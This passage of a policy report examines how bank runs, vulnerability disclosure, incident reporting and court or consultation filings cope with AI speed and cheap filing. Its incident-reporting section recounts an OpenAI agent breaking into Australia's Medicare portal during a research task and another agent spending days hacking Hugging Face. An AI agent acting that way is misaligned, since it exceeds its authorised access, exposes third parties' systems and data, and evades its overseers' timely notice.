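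If lending isn't enough, regulators close the bank and the FDIC looks for a buyer. Regulators prefer to close a bank on a Friday evening, which gives the FDIC about 60 hours to arrange a sale before the branches would normally open on Monday.

### Ten days in 2008, one day in 2023

Washington Mutual, a large savings bank based in Seattle, had lost $6.1 billion over three quarters when customers began withdrawing their deposits in September 2008. The run began on 15 September and customers withdrew $16.7 billion, according to *Washington Mutual Acquired by JPMorgan Chase* (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2008), a press release from the bank's regulator. *Deposit run at WaMu forced their hand, regulators say* (Reckard, 2008) quotes a statement from the regulator that the withdrawals took place over eight business days.

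The regulator closed Washington Mutual on Thursday 25 September, ten days after the run began. The FDIC had already found a buyer through an auction, so it did not need a weekend to find one. The branches opened on Friday morning as part of JPMorgan Chase, which had paid $1.9 billion. The FDIC announced that neither the uninsured depositors nor the insurance fund had lost anything.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Scott and Kortje calculate in *Lender of Last Resort* that by the end of that year the bonds SVB planned to keep were worth $15.1 billion less than its accounts showed. SVB had only about $16 billion of equity, the amount by which its assets exceeded its debts, to absorb the loss. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that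 it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors, and depositors began a run on the bank the next day.

| | Washington Mutual, 2008 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits shortly before | $188.3 billion | $173 billion |
| Withdrawal requests | $16.7 billion in eight business days | $42 billion in one day |
| Share of deposits per business day | 1.1% | About 25% |
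| Expected the next day | Not reported | $100 billion more |

Measured by the share of deposits withdrawn, the run on SVB was more than 20 times as fast as the run on Washington Mutual. The gap is even wider with the figures in the Federal Reserve's review of SVB's failure, which estimates that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days.

Regulators took most of Thursday to learn that there was a run on Silicon Valley Bank. Kitco's *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (2023) quotes Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision. He said that the bank reported stable deposits that morning, that he heard about the outflows in the late afternoon, and that by evening he knew it was "essentially a bank run".

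Meanwhile, SVB was trying to raise cash, first from its Federal Home Loan Bank, one of a group of regional lenders that banks use for ordinary borrowing. Scott and Kortje describe how each attempt failed.

| What SVB tried on 9 March | Why it didn't work that day |
|---|---|
| Borrow $20 billion from the Federal Home Loan Bank | This lender raises money by issuing bonds, and too little of the business day was left |
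| Have the same lender transfer $20 billion of SVB's collateral to the Fed | It first had to recalculate how much collateral it needed for SVB's existing loans |
| Have BNY Mellon, which held securities for SVB, send $20 billion of them to the Fed | BNY Mellon extended its own deadline, but the Fed required a test transfer, which could not take place before the Fed's system closed at 4 p.m. Pacific time |
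| Raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares | Investors committed only $500 million |

SVB ended the day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million. Staff at the bank and the Fed worked through the night, and the $20 billion of securities from BNY Mellon reached the Fed on Friday morning. At Washington Mutual's pace of withdrawals, about $1.9 billion a day for a bank of SVB's size, $20 billion would have lasted more than ten business days. SVB expected to lose $100 billion on Friday, and $20 billion would have covered a fifth of that. Regulators closed the bank at 8:15 a.m. Pacific time, before it opened.

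The weekend still helped, mainly by limiting the damage at other banks. Customers were also fleeing Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed on Sunday. The authorities used a legal exception to protect every depositor at both banks, including the uninsured, and the Fed created an emergency lending program. According to Scott and Kortje, the FDIC estimated in 2024 that protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors would cost $16.3 billion. The slower run on Washington Mutual had cost the insurance fund nothing.

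### Whether faster lending would have saved SVB

People with phones carried out the run on SVB without any AI agents. Many of the bank's customers were start-ups whose investors advised them to leave, and founders spread the news in group chats. Almost 94% of deposits were uninsured, and the ten largest depositors averaged $1.3 billion each, so a few well-connected people with a lot to lose could empty the bank very quickly. SVB's failure shows that people can withdraw their money before safeguards that take days can work, if they can communicate and move money fast enough.

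SVB's problems had built up for years before the run, so people had plenty of time to deal with them. The Fed told SVB in January 2019 that its risk management systems were deficient. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix some of its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. SVB's managers also didn't test in 2022 whether the bank could borrow from the discount window, which would have been careless even if the run had been slow.

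The Fed's review concludes that being better able to raise emergency cash would probably not have saved SVB, though it could have made the failure more orderly. Scott and Kortje are less sure. They agree that SVB was poorly run, but argue that it was solvent under the accounting rules and that the lenders' procedures were too slow.

They disagree partly about whether SVB had enough collateral. Barr told the Senate that it did not. Scott and Kortje estimate that SVB needed to borrow about $101 billion on Friday and had $106.9 billion in collateral. They count the $76.2 billion market value of its remaining bonds with an 8% haircut, plus half the $73.6 billion book value of its loans. However, SVB already had about $13 billion in secured debt to the Federal Home Loan Bank. Setting aside assets to cover that debt leaves about $94 billion, slightly too little. But Scott and Kortje may have valued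 the loans too low, since the bank that later bought them did so at a discount of only about 22%. With that discount and no further haircut on the loans, SVB would have had enough.

The answer depends on what thousands of business loans were worth on one Thursday night. Scott and Kortje acknowledge that the Fed would have struggled to work this out in time, which is a reason for banks and the Fed to value and transfer collateral well before a crisis.

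### Changes since 2023

On 13 March 2023, three days after SVB failed, the Fed dropped its haircuts, or discounts, on government securities used as collateral. A new temporary program offered banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their bonds, so they could borrow against bonds that had lost value instead of selling them. GAO (2023), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that about $74 billion was outstanding by 19 April. The program stopped making new loans in March 2024.

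The Federal Reserve (2025) announced that Fedwire Funds, its system for large payments, would run six days a week instead of five, starting in 2028 or 2029. The system now closes for 50 hours each weekend, from 7 p.m. Eastern time on Friday to 9 p.m. on Sunday. If the extra day keeps the same hours, the closure will shrink to 26 hours.

Running the Fed's payment system for longer hours makes it easier to send cash to a bank in trouble, but it also gives the bank's customers more time to withdraw their money. In its 2024 proposal to run the system every day, the Fed acknowledged that this could worsen weekend outflows from banks under stress. The weekend closure has worked partly because payments stop, but smaller instant payments in the United States already run around the clock. The Fed is still considering whether to open the discount window on more days. If it doesn't, a bank could lose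 deposits on a Sunday and be unable to borrow from the Fed until Monday.

None of this would have helped SVB that Thursday, because SVB was trying to transfer securities, Fedwire Funds moves money, and the failure happened on an ordinary weekday. More than three years later, the Bloomberg editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) was still urging policymakers to stop debating fast runs and put basic protections in place. By comparison, the stock exchanges introduced their first, crude fix five weeks after the flash crash.

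The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) cautions that no single tool will prevent fast runs. It also discusses central bank digital currency, which would let the public hold deposits directly at a central bank. These deposits would be very safe, so people who lost confidence in their own bank could move all their money there at once. Some central banks are therefore considering limiting how much each customer can hold.

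### Deposits that move themselves

On 16 November 2026, Barr, who is still a Fed governor, warned in a speech that AI agents could watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits at high speed. If many did so together, a run could develop within minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the speech, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). No bank run caused by AI agents has been reported, although large banks say that agents are already trying to act in customers' accounts.

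Banks rely heavily on customers not bothering to move their money. Suppose a rival bank offers half a percentage point more interest. On savings of $40,000 that is $200 a year, but many people will put off the hour of forms needed to get it. An agent can fill in the forms at once. If 100,000 customers with $40,000 each use agents that check rates every hour, $4 billion could leave within an hour of the rival's announcement. Deposit insurance would not prevent this, because the customers would be leaving for a better return, not out of fear of losing their money.

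US law restricts weaker banks' use of deposits placed by brokers, partly because this money tends to move when a better offer appears. Banks usually know which deposits came through a broker. An AI agent working inside a customer's own account could move money in the same way, but the deposits would look to the bank like any other customer's. The rule would then not cover them, even though they carry the risk it was meant to limit.

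Agents could also make runs less likely. A person with $1 million at one bank had $750,000 uninsured under the 2023 limit. An agent could divide the money among four banks to keep all of it insured, which few people take the trouble to do. That customer would have no reason to join a run on any of them. The outcome depends on what customers ask for and how the agents work. In simulations reported in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, one type of algorithm was much more prone to runs than another.

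*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that experts consider bank runs by AI agents unlikely any time soon, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. The technical hurdles may be the better protection, because inertia protects a bank only as long as people make the decisions. Once a customer has told an agent to chase the best rate, keeping the money where it is takes more effort than letting the agent move it.

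Banks also face the more immediate problem of telling whether a customer has authorised an agent, which Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists among Barr's concerns. A bank could hold a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it, which would slow the outflow during a run. But customers whose withdrawals are on hold may conclude that the bank has run out of money. A routine delay on every large transfer would cause less alarm than one introduced during a crisis.

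### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Software repair also follows fixed periods. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, commonly tells the software's maker privately and waits up to 90 days before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero team helped establish this custom. It gives the maker time to write and test a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw), and the prospect of publication discourages delay.

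The 90-day wait is safe only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. If outsiders find a given flaw at an average rate of r per day, independently of one another, the chance that at least one finds it within 90 days is 1 − e^(−90r). For a flaw that outsiders would find about once in three years, the chance is 8%. If AI agents search ten times as fast, it rises to 56%. The 90-day custom thus depends on an unstated assumption that searching is slow and laborious.

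Releasing the patch exposes the flaw to anyone who can compare the old and new versions of the program. If the new version rejects file names longer than 255 characters and the old one accepted them, an attacker knows to try a very long file name on any computer that still runs the old version. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in the speech *Agents of change* that attackers can work backwards from patches in this way if users are slow to install them. Agents that can quickly read and test code leave users less time to install the patch.

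Installing every patch immediately is risky too. Breeden pointed to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread disruption in 2024. A bank that tests each patch for a week protects itself against that sort of failure but remains exposed to attackers during that week.

In a 2021 directive, the US cybersecurity agency CISA generally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The deadline limited how long an agency was exposed, but attackers could still get in during those two weeks.

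Defenders have one advantage in that the strongest AI models are not immediately available to everyone. Breeden said that open-source models may trail the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. Suppose defenders find a flaw with a new closed model, and attackers can find it only once an equally capable open model appears. If that takes four months, or about 120 days, a maker that uses the full 90 days to release a patch leaves its users about 30 days to install it. An attacker with access to a closed model would not have to wait.

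The French technology news site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. That is more than 300 a day, although no single organisation uses all the affected software. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Finding flaws can also outpace fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had been marked as fixed. Some of the reports may have been recent, so the figure doesn't show that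 maintainers had missed a deadline. But a volunteer who can properly fix one flaw a week needs almost two years to fix 100, even with a 90-day limit.

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic, so most newly found flaws have not led to known attacks. Defenders who could tell in advance which flaws attackers will use could fix those first. But the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too, from under 700 to about 1,400 a year. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed so far.

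Large companies have shown that they can speed up repair too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). This supports the view that institutions can adapt, at least when they have Microsoft's resources. Microsoft's customers, many of which have far fewer staff, then had to install the patches.

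Breeden also considered how banks could keep serving customers when patching comes too late. One model is Ukraine's "Power Banking" program of 2022. Breeden asked whether banks need similar systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Such a backup wouldn't prevent an attack, but it would let customers keep paying for food, giving engineers more time to repair the damaged system before the attack caused serious harm. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the bank's policy committee judged that growing AI capabilities were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

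### Reporting an incident after the agent has finished

After something has gone wrong, a prompt incident report lets the victim close a security hole, warns others who use the same software and helps the authorities find out who was responsible. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

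In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. *OpenAI agent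 hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe, at that stage, that the agent had accessed personal information.

| Event (Australian time) | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
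| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| The public learns of it | 24 September | 97 |

Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A strict deadline would have helped, but the clock would have started only on day 54, when OpenAI documented the breach. If OpenAI had reported it 72 hours later, Services Australia would have received the email on day 57 instead of day 83. If it had reported after 15 days, the email would have arrived on day 69. The two state laws might not have applied at all, since they cover only critical incidents and require developers to report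 to state authorities, but not to warn a foreign agency.

OpenAI found the breach during a review of old records covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Searching that many runs is hard even with good tools. If a program screened two billion and flagged only one in a million, staff would still have to read 2,000 cases. A 72-hour deadline assumes that a company soon knows when it has had a serious incident, as it usually would if an employee had caused the damage in front of colleagues, but discovering an incident caused by an agent can take far longer than writing the report.

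By then the agent had finished, so no report could have stopped it. But the flaw in the portal was still there, and for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI was in much the same position as a researcher who had discovered a vulnerability. It sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone there saw it, and then a weekend passed before staff began to test whether the flaw was real.

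People acting without AI can be just as slow to report breaches. Auditors found that Services Australia notified the national privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between mid-2018 and mid-2025. It reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took about 29 days from documenting the Medicare breach to sending its email. Much of the delay therefore looks like ordinary institutional slowness, though AI agents made it more dangerous.

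The victim sometimes notices an attack before the agent's developer does. Another OpenAI agent spent days breaking into the technology company Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. A report from OpenAI would have come too late to help stop that attack. The Medicare portal's operators did not notice first and depended on OpenAI to tell them.

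The Australian government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that rarely checks its agents' records will rarely have to report anything. If the deadline runs from the incident, the developer has a reason to check early. But a company that finds a three-month-old breach will already have missed the deadline and will be tempted not to report it.

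## Courts and public consultations when filing becomes cheap

Anyone can sue, comment on a draft rule, ask a public body for its records, complain to an ombudsman or report a bug in a program. These procedures stay workable largely because using them takes effort. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected examples of surges in demand that officials or other credible observers blame on AI. They found that the hardest-hit services had been resilient because of "friction rather than design". Speed matters less here than in a stock market, because a court can take a year over each case and still work well if not too many people sue.

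### Effort as a filter

In the simplest model, a person files when the chance of success times the prize, V, exceeds the cost of filing, c, so the lowest chance worth pursuing is c/V. If the prize is $10,000 and filing takes $500 worth of time and trouble, that threshold is 5%. If an AI system writes the papers and the cost drops to $5, the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000.

The expense and effort of filing have never screened claims by merit alone. Nobody spends $500 to collect a certain $100, but many people would spend $5. Cheap filing therefore lets in strong claims for small sums as well as weak claims for large ones. The effort also varies from person to person. A letter that takes a lawyer an hour can take someone who reads poorly a whole weekend, so some people with good claims have always been kept out.

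Court fees limit how much AI can lower the cost of filing a case. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) notes that US federal courts charge $405 to open a civil case. If AI cuts the drafting cost from $500 to $5, the total cost falls only from $905 to $410. The lowest chance of winning that makes a $10,000 claim worth filing then falls from about 9% to about 4%.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) adds the option of hiring a lawyer to the model. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins half the time, while a person acting alone spends $1,000 worth of effort on drafting and wins one time in ten. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and $22,500. Smaller claims aren't worth bringing, and larger ones justify a lawyer. If AI removes 90% of the drafting effort, the range widens to between $1,000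 and $24,750. (The lower limit is d/s and the upper limit is (L − d)/(w − s), where d is the drafting cost, L the lawyer's price, and s and w the chances of winning alone and with a lawyer.) In this example, most of the new cases come from people who would otherwise have given up, and lawyers lose few clients.

### How a queue grows

An office with spare capacity can absorb extra filings, but delays don't grow in proportion to the number of filings. Assuming one queue with random arrivals and random handling times, if an office can handle μ filings a day and receives λ, a filing takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) days from arrival to completion. An office that can handle 100 filings a day would perform as follows.

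| Filings arriving per day | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 day |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 120 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 20 a day |

If a court can process 100 filings a day, an increase from 90 to 99 a day is a rise of only 10%, but it makes the average time a filing takes ten times as long. At 120 a day, the backlog reaches 5,000 after a year of 250 working days, and anyone who files then will wait about 50 working days.

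Longer filings have the same effect as more filings. If 90 still arrive each day but each takes 10% longer to read, the office can handle only about 91 a day, and the average time rises from 0.1 day to 1.1 days. Schmitz and colleagues observe that many public services run close to capacity because of tight budgets. Such an office can appear to keep up for years and then fall far behind after a modest rise in the number or length of filings.

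### The net neutrality comments

The filter had already failed in one large public consultation before AI agents existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to a 2021 report by the New York Attorney General, as covered by Arbel (2021).

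Both sides of the net neutrality debate benefited from fake comments. The broadband industry paid marketing firms more than $4 million, and the firms produced 8.5 million fake comments, about two per dollar. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). A single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

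The harm this does depends on what the agency wants from a consultation. The 22 million comments were worthless as a measure of public opinion. An agency looking for arguments it has missed loses less, because a million copies of one letter contain one argument and software can group the copies. Language models make grouping harder because they can easily word every letter differently.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

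The best counts since the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 come from US federal courts. Shah and Levy counted civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. These cases averaged 23,210 a year from fiscal 2005 to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. (Fiscal years end on 30 September.) Their share of all civil cases, with the same exclusions, rose from about 11% to 16.8%. The count for fiscal 2026 had reached 29,323 as of May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs without lawyers, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

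Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, tried to separate the effect of AI from other causes. In each of 89 federal districts, they compared cases from people outside prison with petitions from prisoners, who mostly can't use chatbots. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a change in how clerks record cases. By 2025, the share of cases without a lawyer had risen by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for an earlier trend. The 6.6-point estimate is higher than the raw 5.2-point rise outside prison partly because more prisoners had lawyers by the end.

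Most of the relative rise came in 2025, when it reached 6.6 points, up from 0.3 in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024. That timing fits the spread of chatbots, but it also fits a rival explanation in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy. Household debt was rising, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. The comparison with prisoners can't rule this out, because those pressures fall mainly on people outside prison.

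The types of case give somewhat more support to AI as the explanation. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 38% of civil rights cases in 2025, up from an average of 26% between 2010 and 2022. In intellectual property, where a good complaint is only a small part of the work, their share barely changed. According to the critique, poorer people bring simpler cases, so hardship would produce the same pattern. But Zhang and colleagues also looked at small claims in California, where the form is one page long and lawyers may not appear, and found no rise. Hardship should have increased those claims too, whereas AI saves little effort on such a short form. This is useful evidence, though it covers only one state.

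Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The Georgetown critique points out that such detectors make many mistakes and that nobody had validated this one on legal writing. The single flag among the 800 older complaints suggests that false alarms are rare, at least for legal writing from before ChatGPT. The detector may still miss AI text that people have edited. The sample also included complaints by lawyers and had too few by self-represented plaintiffs, so the 18% isn't an estimate for that group.

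### More access, few wins

Federal courts have not slowed down so far. Shah and Levy found that cases without a lawyer take about as long as they did before the pandemic, but each one generates more entries in the court's record. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 23.3 entries in the first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose 158%. Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

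Stable case durations are only mildly reassuring, because an office at 95% of its capacity can seem to run as smoothly as one at 80% and still be close to a sharp slowdown. Federal courts also have few ways to expand, since Congress sets the number of judges and current guidance forbids judges to use AI to draft opinions.

Few of the new plaintiffs win. Among cases that ended within 180 days, outright wins stayed below 1%, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and dismissals by a judge from 60% to 63%. The counts rose much more, from roughly 390 settlements a quarter to over 900 and from roughly 1,200 dismissals to over 2,500. Judges dismissed about two and a half additional cases for each additional settlement. Some of the settlements may have been small payments to end a case.

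*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints with and without signs of AI drafting in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes, all from after the release of ChatGPT. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with AI-like text and 53.6% of the others. The AI-like complaints cited more legal authorities but won no more often. They were also more likely to come from first-time plaintiffs, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are behind the surge.

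These results suggest that AI does far more to make filing a case easier than to improve the chance of winning it. The filter model predicts this, since easier drafting lowers c without changing the strength of the claim. The model also predicts that the average quality of cases should fall, but Shah and Levy saw little sign of that in the overall outcomes.

### Complaints and requests

Outside the federal courts, the evidence is broader but weaker. Schmitz and colleagues gathered 84 cases of "agentic flooding" in 11 countries, from benefit claims to planning consultations. They began with 2,288 candidate services and kept a case only if a government source or a credible outsider had publicly blamed AI for a surge. Government officials did so in 58 of the 84 cases. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the surges, and some of them began before ChatGPT was released.

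Nearly all the cases involve people who have a chatbot write the text and then submit it themselves. AI agents that find the right website, fill in the form and follow up on their own don't yet appear in the data. A column in Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could write and submit an appeal against a British local property tax with one click, for about 12 pence. Most of the current figures therefore date from before filing became that cheap.

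Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Сизов (2026) in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau grew fivefold over the same period. In some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, the caseload grew by 55% in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

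Claims to British employment tribunals rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims rose by 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Tribunal judges warned that AI was adding to both the volume and the complexity of submissions.

Other causes often contribute too. The UK's Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes the increase partly to AI and partly to a new law on tenants' rights and greater awareness of those rights. Without a comparison group like the prisoners, nobody can tell how much of the increase each one caused.

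The anecdotes are more dramatic than many of the counts. According to 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, a caseworker for a British member of parliament said that about half the emails the office received used AI in some form. An association of local government lawyers said most complaints were ten times longer than before, and one ran to about 200 pages. But the record 4,769 information requests that Transport for London received in 2025–26 were only 5% above its previous peak. Staff may still be right that their work has grown, because a count of requests doesn't measure how long each one takes to read.

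### The bug reports that got better

A bug bounty is a reward that a software project pays for reports of security flaws. Checking a report takes an expert hours, and writing a plausible one used to take hours too. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many worthless AI-written reports that it ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

According to the news site LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had tried milder remedies first. He asked people filing reports whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped a little.

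Ending the bounty reduced the reward for filing a report instead of making filing harder. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had stopped. Reports still arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that described a real vulnerability had recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day. He was working longer hours than ever.

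The rise in recorded vulnerabilities across the industry suggests that AI models also became better at finding flaws during those months, so the end of the bounty may be only part of the reason the reports improved. The project went from receiving too many bad reports to receiving more good ones than it could easily handle, and a filter that screens out worthless filings doesn't help when most filings deserve an answer.

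### The forecast of denial-of-service attacks

In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond forecasts what would happen if the US government hardly changed while AI advanced. In his forecast, between 2032 and 2035, regulators can't keep track of the economy, and some suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks", a term for flooding a website with so many requests that real visitors can't get through. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which have to sort disputes by type, and more and more cases move to private arbitration with AI judges.

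Hammond expected AI-written emails to flood US legislators' offices between 2028 and 2031, but staff in British legislators' offices were already complaining of much the same in 2026. The number of US federal lawsuits filed without lawyers has almost doubled. The courts still finish cases at the usual pace, though, and Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far. They expect governments to be able to stop most floods, as in earlier surges, but with some harm to the public.

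The comparison with an attack is also imperfect because an attacker's requests are worthless to everyone else, whereas many of the new filings come from people with a real grievance. Some of them have a legal right to what they ask for. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budget for benefits on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past. If AI helps the rest to claim, the budget will be too small even though every claim is valid. The Georgetown critique makes a similar point about courts, and objects to calling people a burden for using the only legal help they can afford.

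Hammond's forecast is strongest where an institution can't use AI to respond. An agency can use AI to sort filings, and governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges. Wiltshire Council in England is considering software that would summarise long emails and draft replies. Most of these tools handle one step and leave the decision to a person. They could still make a large difference when an office is near capacity. If 120 filings arrive each day at the office that can handle 100, and software correctly deals with 30 of them, the remaining 90 take a tenth of a day each on average, including the wait, and no backlog builds up.

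However, people will also use AI to write filings that get past the software. Both sides of a case in federal court already produce more paper than before. If this continues, an agency may need steadily better tools to do the same amount of work.

### Who loses by each remedy

Governments responded to 56% of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, but most of the responses were small. In 14 cases they made filing harder, and the main ways of doing this exclude different people.

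| Remedy | What it stops | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Weak claims, however cheap they are to write | People with little money, and people with good claims to small sums |
| Identity check | Comments under invented or stolen names | People without documents, and people who need to stay anonymous |
| Limit per person | Mass filing by one person | Journalists and campaigners who have good reasons to file often |
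| Word limit or fixed form | Very long submissions | People with complicated cases |
| Automated triage | Delay caused by simple or hopeless filings | People whose good claims the software misjudges |

Each remedy works against only some kinds of mass filing. Identity checks would have made most of the fake comments of 2017 much harder to send, but they would do nothing about the federal lawsuits, because the plaintiffs are real people using their own names. Limiting how many suits each person can file wouldn't help either if most of the growth comes from people who sue once. Limits also require some form of identity check, as curl's experience with new accounts shows. Japanese officials instead blocked submissions from certain internet addresses in one consultation, which can also shut out people who share a connection.

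Fees deter weak claims even when writing costs nothing. In the earlier example, a $495 fee would raise the lowest chance of success at which filing is worthwhile back to 5%. But it would also deter someone with a 90% chance of recovering $300, whose expected gain is only $270. Refunding the fee to people who succeed would solve that problem. This person would then expect to pay $5 for the writing plus a 10% risk of losing $495, or about $55 in total. Someone with a 1% chance at $10,000 would still not file, because the expected cost of about $495 exceeds the expected gain of $100.

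A refundable fee still excludes anyone who can't raise $495 up front. The court would also have to decide what counts as success. Outright wins are so rare that, unless settlements counted too, almost every plaintiff without a lawyer would expect to lose the money. The law in many countries forbids charging for welfare applications. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for information requests after a wave of AI-written requests.

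The people who lose out under triage are harder to see. If one in 20 of the 30 filings that software removes each day was a good claim, the institution would wrongly turn away 375 people a year. Unlike people who object to a fee, they may never learn the reason. Letting them request a human review would catch some of these errors, but an AI agent can request one for every rejected filing, and the queue would return.

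Redesigning a service can avoid some of these losses. An agency that already holds the necessary records can pay a benefit without an application. Such a redesign can take years and often needs new legislation, while an agency with a payment system can introduce a fee almost at once. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments that wait for a surge to resort to fees and other obstacles. They advise governments to look now for services that offer something valuable and that difficult paperwork has so far protected from a surge, with tax returns and court claims among the most likely candidates.

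## Liability and enforcement after the event

The threat of punishment, like a court fee, is meant to make people think before they act. Much of the law on markets and cartels relies on that threat, which can work no matter how fast a program acts, as long as someone who controls the program faces it.

### When a penalty deters

A fine deters someone who cares only about money if pF > g, where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and g is the gain. A trader who can make $1 million by breaking the law, with a one in ten chance of getting caught, will be deterred only if the fine exceeds $10 million. If the authorities also take back the gain, the condition becomes p(F + g) > g, and any fine above $9 million is enough.

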